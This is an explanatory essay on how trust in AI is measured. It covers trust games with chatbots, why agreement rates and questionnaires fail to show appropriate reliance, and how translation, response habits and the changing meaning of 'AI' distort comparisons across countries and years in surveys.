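Few studies have given people both a trust questionnaire and a game played with an AI for money. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, did so with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with a chatbot for a few minutes in their own language about everyday topics such as food. Some got a more humanlike chatbot, with a name, emojis, a warmer tone or less regular timing. Participants then answered questions such as "How much do you trust the AI system?" and played the game. Each had 100 points, worth real money, and the researchers tripled any points the participant sent to the AI.

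People rated the most humanlike version as more humanlike, but they did not send it more points than the least humanlike one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out anything larger than 0.20. Across all six countries, humanlike design did not raise trust ratings either. The two measures agree only in showing no effect, which two unrelated measures could also do. But within individual countries, Brazilians reported more trust in a humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less in one of the humanlike versions. These results are exploratory, with about 100 people per version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about any country.

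The article compares the effects of the design on each measure, not whether people who gave high ratings also sent more points. There is reason to expect only a weak relationship between the two. Participants rated a chatbot that had been talking about food, and one question asked whether its information was correct. In the game, they heard that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so a person could reasonably trust the chatbot's recipes completely and still send it nothing. The question and the behaviour don't match by Ajzen and Fishbein's standard. Asking people before the game how many points they expect the AI to return would allow a fairer comparison.

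### Why neither measure shows calibration

Even a questionnaire that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether people rely on the AI when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on this problem and defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Only 22 studies out of 729 search results met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. The review excluded studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer.

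The experiment with students illustrates why agreement is not enough. People agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, and the AI was right in 73% of cases, which looks like a perfect match. Here are three possible participants who each agreed with it 11 times out of 15:

| | Right advice accepted (of 11) | Wrong advice accepted (of 4) | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 0 | 73% | 15 |
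| Second | 9 | 2 | 73% | 11 |
| Third | 7 | 4 | 73% | 7 |

The first participant relies on the AI perfectly, and the third is right less often than someone guessing at random. The second resembles the average person in the experiment. Participants' final decisions were right 73% of the time. Together with the agreement rate, this implies that they accepted about nine of the 11 correct predictions and two of the four wrong ones, so they were better than chance at spotting bad advice.

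A trust score is no better at distinguishing these three people, since any of them could give the AI a 5 for dependability. It may also miss changes in reliance. People who had to decide before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than people who saw it immediately, yet the procedure had no overall effect on reported trust. Participants who felt they knew more about university studies reported more trust but relied on the AI no more or less. In *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026), people's trust ratings for a robot seemed to reflect the tone of the interaction more than whether the task succeeded.

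To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know which advice was right, and they learn more if people decide both before and after seeing it. They can then calculate how often people who were wrong at first adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resist wrong advice. Both rates can be noisy. If the advice is wrong in only four cases, a participant who got two of them right unaided has only two chances to resist it, so the rate for resisting wrong advice can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Raees and Papangelis also found that studies define and calculate appropriate reliance in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

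Trust ratings are still useful alongside such a measure because they help explain it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, recommends McGrath and colleagues' three-item form for research on trust calibration, but warns that a high or low score cannot establish good judgement. If two users accept wrong advice, but one reports high trust and the other low, they probably need different help. The first may need to see the AI's error rate. The second already doubts the AI and may be following it for lack of time or confidence, in which case another warning about its errors would achieve little.

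## Comparing trust scores across groups, countries and years

Researchers often compare the average trust scores of men and women, of two countries, or of one country in different years. These comparisons assume that people with equal trust give equal answers, whichever group they belong to. Translation, national differences in how people use rating options, and changes in what "AI" refers to can all make this assumption false.

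### How a translation can create a difference

Suppose people in two countries trust AI equally and rate the same five items, one of which is "The AI is dependable". The translator for the second country finds no exact equivalent of "dependable" and picks a word closer to "useful". People agree more readily that AI is useful, so at every level of trust their answers to this item are one point higher than in the first country. The other four items work the same way in both languages.

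The five-item average is then 1 / 5 = 0.2 points higher in the second country. If scores within each country have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, about as large as the drop in human-like trust that Liu and colleagues found when they labelled a chatbot "Chinese".

A larger sample makes the mistake more convincing because it shrinks the standard error. With 1,000 people in each country, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 × √(2/1000) = 0.036, so the gap is more than five standard errors wide and any significance test will detect it. Coefficient alpha doesn't reveal the mistake either, because adding a point to every answer in one country doesn't change how the items correlate there.

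### Three levels of measurement invariance

To test for problems of this kind, researchers treat each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

An item's intercept is the answer expected from someone at a fixed reference level of trust. Its loading is how many points the expected answer rises when trust rises by one unit. Measurement invariance means that items relate to trust in the same way in each group. It has three main levels, and each includes the requirements of those above it in the table.

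| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure ("configural") | Which items belong to which factor | Whether trust has the same parts |
| Same loadings ("metric") | How much each answer rises with trust | How trust relates to other things, and how much it changes |
| Same intercepts ("scalar") | The answer expected at a given level of trust | Average trust |

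The mistranslation changes the item's intercept but not its loading. Researchers therefore couldn't compare the two countries' average scores, but they could still test whether an explanation raises trust equally in both, because the extra point is there before and after the explanation and cancels out. If the loading were also half as large in the second country, the same rise in trust would move answers to that item only half as far, and comparing changes would be misleading too.

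Researchers usually fit a model to both groups at once, force the factor loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well, and check whether the fit gets worse at each step. They commonly accept each constraint if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than 0.01.

Such a test compares items only with one another. If the translation raised answers to all five items by one point, the result would look exactly like a real difference in trust, and the test would not detect the problem. The statistics also cannot establish which item is at fault. The data in the example would look the same if people in the second country really trusted AI more and their answers to the other four items were too low. Researchers normally assume that most items are sound. Interviews with bilingual people can provide better grounds for that assumption.

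### What researchers have tested

*Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* (Cai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a careful translation of the Jian scale. Two psychology researchers translated the items independently, a bilingual psychologist translated the agreed version back into English, and ten people looked for unclear items. Translating back catches changes in meaning but can miss changes in how strong a word is. For example, a Chinese word may be translated back as "dependable" even though Chinese speakers apply it more freely than English speakers apply "dependable".

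The translated items form the same two factors as the English ones, although only Chinese people answered them. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether the loadings or intercepts match those of the English version, though they say their work will help cross-cultural comparison. They also describe the scale as measuring a general propensity to trust automated systems, while the American viewers of the chatbot videos rated one particular AI, so a comparison of the two countries' averages would also compare trust in different things.

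Rafikova and Voronin's 2026 Russian adaptation has nearly the same eight parts as the English original by Larasati and colleagues. But the original was about AI that assesses health risks, while Lai and colleagues list the Russian version as a measure of trust in a generative AI chatbot. Even if loadings and intercepts were equal between groups within Russia, such as men and women, that would not justify comparing Russian averages with those from the English original.

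Comparisons within one country avoid translation but still need equal intercepts. In *Trust in AI*, Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) developed a 21-item scale for distance learners at a university in Türkiye. Forcing the loadings to be equal for men and women left the CFI unchanged at 0.944, which is good evidence for the second level of invariance. They then constrained the relations among the factors and finally the error variances. The final step added 24 constraints, which matches the model's 21 error variances and three links between errors, so it didn't constrain the intercepts. This step lowered the CFI by 0.010 and significantly worsened the fit, and Üstün and colleagues accept that they can't clearly claim this strictest form of invariance.

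They nevertheless treat equal loadings as sufficient for comparing men's and women's averages, and call the scale free from gender-based bias. In a further sample of 118 students, the averages were almost identical (66.95 for men and 67.38 for women). That result doesn't show that the scale is unbiased, because a biased item could cancel out a real difference. The sample was also too small to rule out a true difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

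Sun and colleagues tested their generative-AI scale in China and the United States and found the same structure and equal loadings. The intercepts of some items differed, so they let those intercepts vary between the countries. This partial invariance lets researchers compare average trust within the statistical model, which relies on the remaining items, but a simple average of all the answers still includes the items that differ. In their conclusion, Sun and colleagues write only that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups", and a reader who relied on that might well compare simple averages.

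Sun and colleagues also grouped people by their scores and found that Americans had about half the odds of Chinese participants of belonging to the most trusting group. Even with perfect invariance, this result would not establish a difference between the two countries, because the samples came from different online panels, the Americans in the second survey were ten years older on average, and the Chinese participants rated generative AI as more important in their daily lives.

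Other researchers have not yet tested measurement invariance, and Lai and colleagues leave it to future research. Such tests are most needed when a scale is meant for comparisons. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, for example, recommends its questionnaire about language models for comparing groups and monitoring changes over time.

### What global surveys ask

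Opinion surveys cover far more people than these studies but tend to ask fewer questions on each topic. If a survey has only one question about trust, researchers can't test it for invariance because there is no other item to compare it with.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They report separate figures for advanced and emerging economies:

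| | All countries | Advanced | Emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Accept its use | 72% | 65% | 84% |
| Use it regularly | 66% | 58% | 80% |

The choice of question makes a bigger difference than the type of economy. Since 72% accept AI and only 46% are willing to trust it, at least 26% accept it without being willing to trust it. Likewise, at least 20% use it regularly without being willing to trust it. About two in three employees reported relying on AI's output without evaluating it. People also trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society, so a survey that asked only whether AI gives useful answers would measure more trust than one that asked about safety.

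Summaries of the study have changed the meaning of its main result. Gillespie and colleagues write that 54% of people are "wary about trusting AI", but the university's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, describes more than half as "unwilling to trust AI". The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* gives the share who are willing as 46%. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the 54% includes people who were undecided.

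Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page about the study has a headline saying that Australian workers "lead the world in mistrust of AI". The figure beneath it is the 30% of Australians who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the lowest share of any country in the study. That question is about AI's overall effect, and a person can trust a program to summarise a report while expecting AI to do more harm than good. Melbourne Business School also reports that 65% of Australians expect a range of benefits from AI and that half use it regularly.

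Country comparisons also look different when surveys ask about concern instead of trust. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans, although in the Melbourne study trust was higher in emerging economies as a group than in advanced ones.

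People can trust AI and be concerned about it at the same time. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, used a nationally representative survey in China to study what they call "vigilant trust", in which people expect benefits from AI while remaining aware of its risks. People with this attitude would raise China's rank on trust and might also raise its rank on concern.

### How large a gap is convincing

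Suppose that willingness to trust is normally distributed and that people above a certain point say they are willing. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, like the one caused by the mistranslated item, would raise the share who say so from 39% to about 49%. Two countries whose survey results differ by ten percentage points could therefore have equal trust.

The 18-point gap between advanced and emerging economies corresponds to a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations, nearly twice as large. It is also an average over many countries and languages, so no single translation could explain it. People in emerging economies also report using AI more and having more training in it, and those answers depend less on how people interpret a rating scale. A real difference in attitude is the most plausible explanation for at least part of the gap.

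Some of the remaining gap may come from who took part. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust among people who were younger, had higher incomes or had been to university. If a survey over-represents these groups more in emerging economies than elsewhere, it will exaggerate the gap.

### National habits and local standards

People in different countries also use rating options differently. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared the answers of secondary-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the American students chose the ends of the scale more often than the other three groups. Chen and colleagues reported that these habits did not alter their comparisons of average answers.

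Such habits can affect percentages more than averages. Suppose 10% of a country's people are slightly willing to trust AI but prefer to mark the midpoint. On a seven-point scale, each of them answers 4 instead of 5, which lowers the national average by only 0.1 points. But the share counted as "willing" falls by 10 percentage points, and if the survey counts everyone else as wary, the wary share rises by the same amount.

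People also judge themselves against those around them. In 2002 Steven Heine and colleagues argued that this hides differences between cultures, because Japanese respondents rating their own collectivism compare themselves with other Japanese people, while Canadians compare themselves with other Canadians. When the researchers asked people who had lived in both cultures to compare themselves with one or the other, the answers depended on which culture the question named.

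In questionnaires about trust in AI, items about the person are the most susceptible to this problem. Someone who consults a chatbot three times a day may disagree with "My tendency to trust machines is high" if her colleagues use one every hour. In a country where few people use AI, she might agree. Items about the machine, such as "The AI is reliable", are less susceptible, but people may still compare an AI with the doctors, officials or search engines available to them. An AI that is right 80% of the time may seem reliable to someone who would otherwise get no advice.

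### When "AI" changes its meaning

Gillespie and colleagues compared survey answers from 17 countries in 2022 and 2024 and found that people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so many respondents would have thought of voice assistants or shopping recommendations in 2022, and of chatbots that write essays and sometimes invent facts in 2024.

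Suppose people rate their trust in AI at 5 when they think of recommendation systems and 4 when they think of chatbots. If the share who think of chatbots rises from 20% to 70%, the average falls from 4.8 to 4.3, even though nobody's trust in either has changed. The fall still reflects public opinion, since "AI" now makes more people think of a less trusted kind of system. But it would be wrong to conclude that people had lost trust in the systems they already used.

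The topics people discuss when they talk about AI can change quickly. Lai and colleagues used AI to classify posts about the social effects of generative AI on the Chinese social network Weibo from January 2023 to August 2024. The share about work and productivity fell by 8.3 percentage points, while the shares about education and emotional interaction rose by 6.6 and 4.0 points. When they held the mix of topics constant, they found no systematic change in how favourable the posts were. Posts are not trust ratings, and the people who write them may differ from the wider public, but this result is what one would expect if opinions of particular uses were fairly stable and attention moved between them.

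Interviews in the same study suggest why the mix matters. One participant worried little about accuracy in AI-written stories but was very sceptical of AI-written news. Another trusted AI for practical help at work but distrusted it for news and on social media. Their answers to a general question about AI may depend on which use comes to mind.

Scores on individual items can also change over time without a change in trust. The scale by Sun and colleagues includes "The AI is efficient in that it works very quickly" as a measure of competence trust. If chatbots become faster, scores on this item will rise even among people who trust the content no more than before. Comparisons between years therefore require equal intercepts, as comparisons between countries do.

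### Remedies and their limits

Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, deal with differences in how people use response options. Respondents rate themselves and an invented person whose description is the same everywhere. For trust in AI, the description might read, "Ana asks a chatbot to draft letters to her bank. She reads each draft once and usually sends it unchanged." If two people in different countries both rate their own trust at 4, but one rates Ana's at 3 and the other rates it at 6, the first apparently trusts chatbots more than Ana does and the second trusts them less.

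In King and colleagues' own study, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but correcting for the vignette ratings reversed the order. The method assumes that people judge Ana by the same standard as themselves, and that her description conveys the same amount of trust everywhere. The second assumption could easily fail, because sending an unchecked letter takes more trust where Ana could lose her account over a mistake than where banks forgive mistakes. Vignettes also need translating, and they lengthen the survey.

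Alignment, a statistical method that Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014, is used to compare many groups when exact invariance fails, as it often does with dozens of countries. It estimates the group averages that leave most items working nearly the same way across groups and a few working clearly differently. In the worked example, it would attribute the whole gap to "dependable" and estimate equal trust in the two countries. The method needs several items, and its estimates are wrong if most of them are biased in the same direction. A national habit of agreeing with statements would cause this bias in a questionnaire made up of favourable items.

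Neither method ensures that respondents mean the same thing by "AI". Researchers can reduce this problem by naming a system and a task, for instance by asking how willing people are to follow ChatGPT's advice on the dose of a common painkiller without checking it. The answers are weak evidence about trust in AI in general, however. Comparisons across countries and years also remain imperfect, because people in some countries mainly use other systems and the company may replace the model behind ChatGPT between surveys.

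Using the same recording of a chatbot in every survey would avoid this among people who speak the same language, but their standards could still change. People who have used much better chatbots since the first survey may rate the old recording lower, even if their trust in the AI they use has grown. Researchers who want to follow trust over several years would have to ask about both the old recording and a current system, and report the two results separately.
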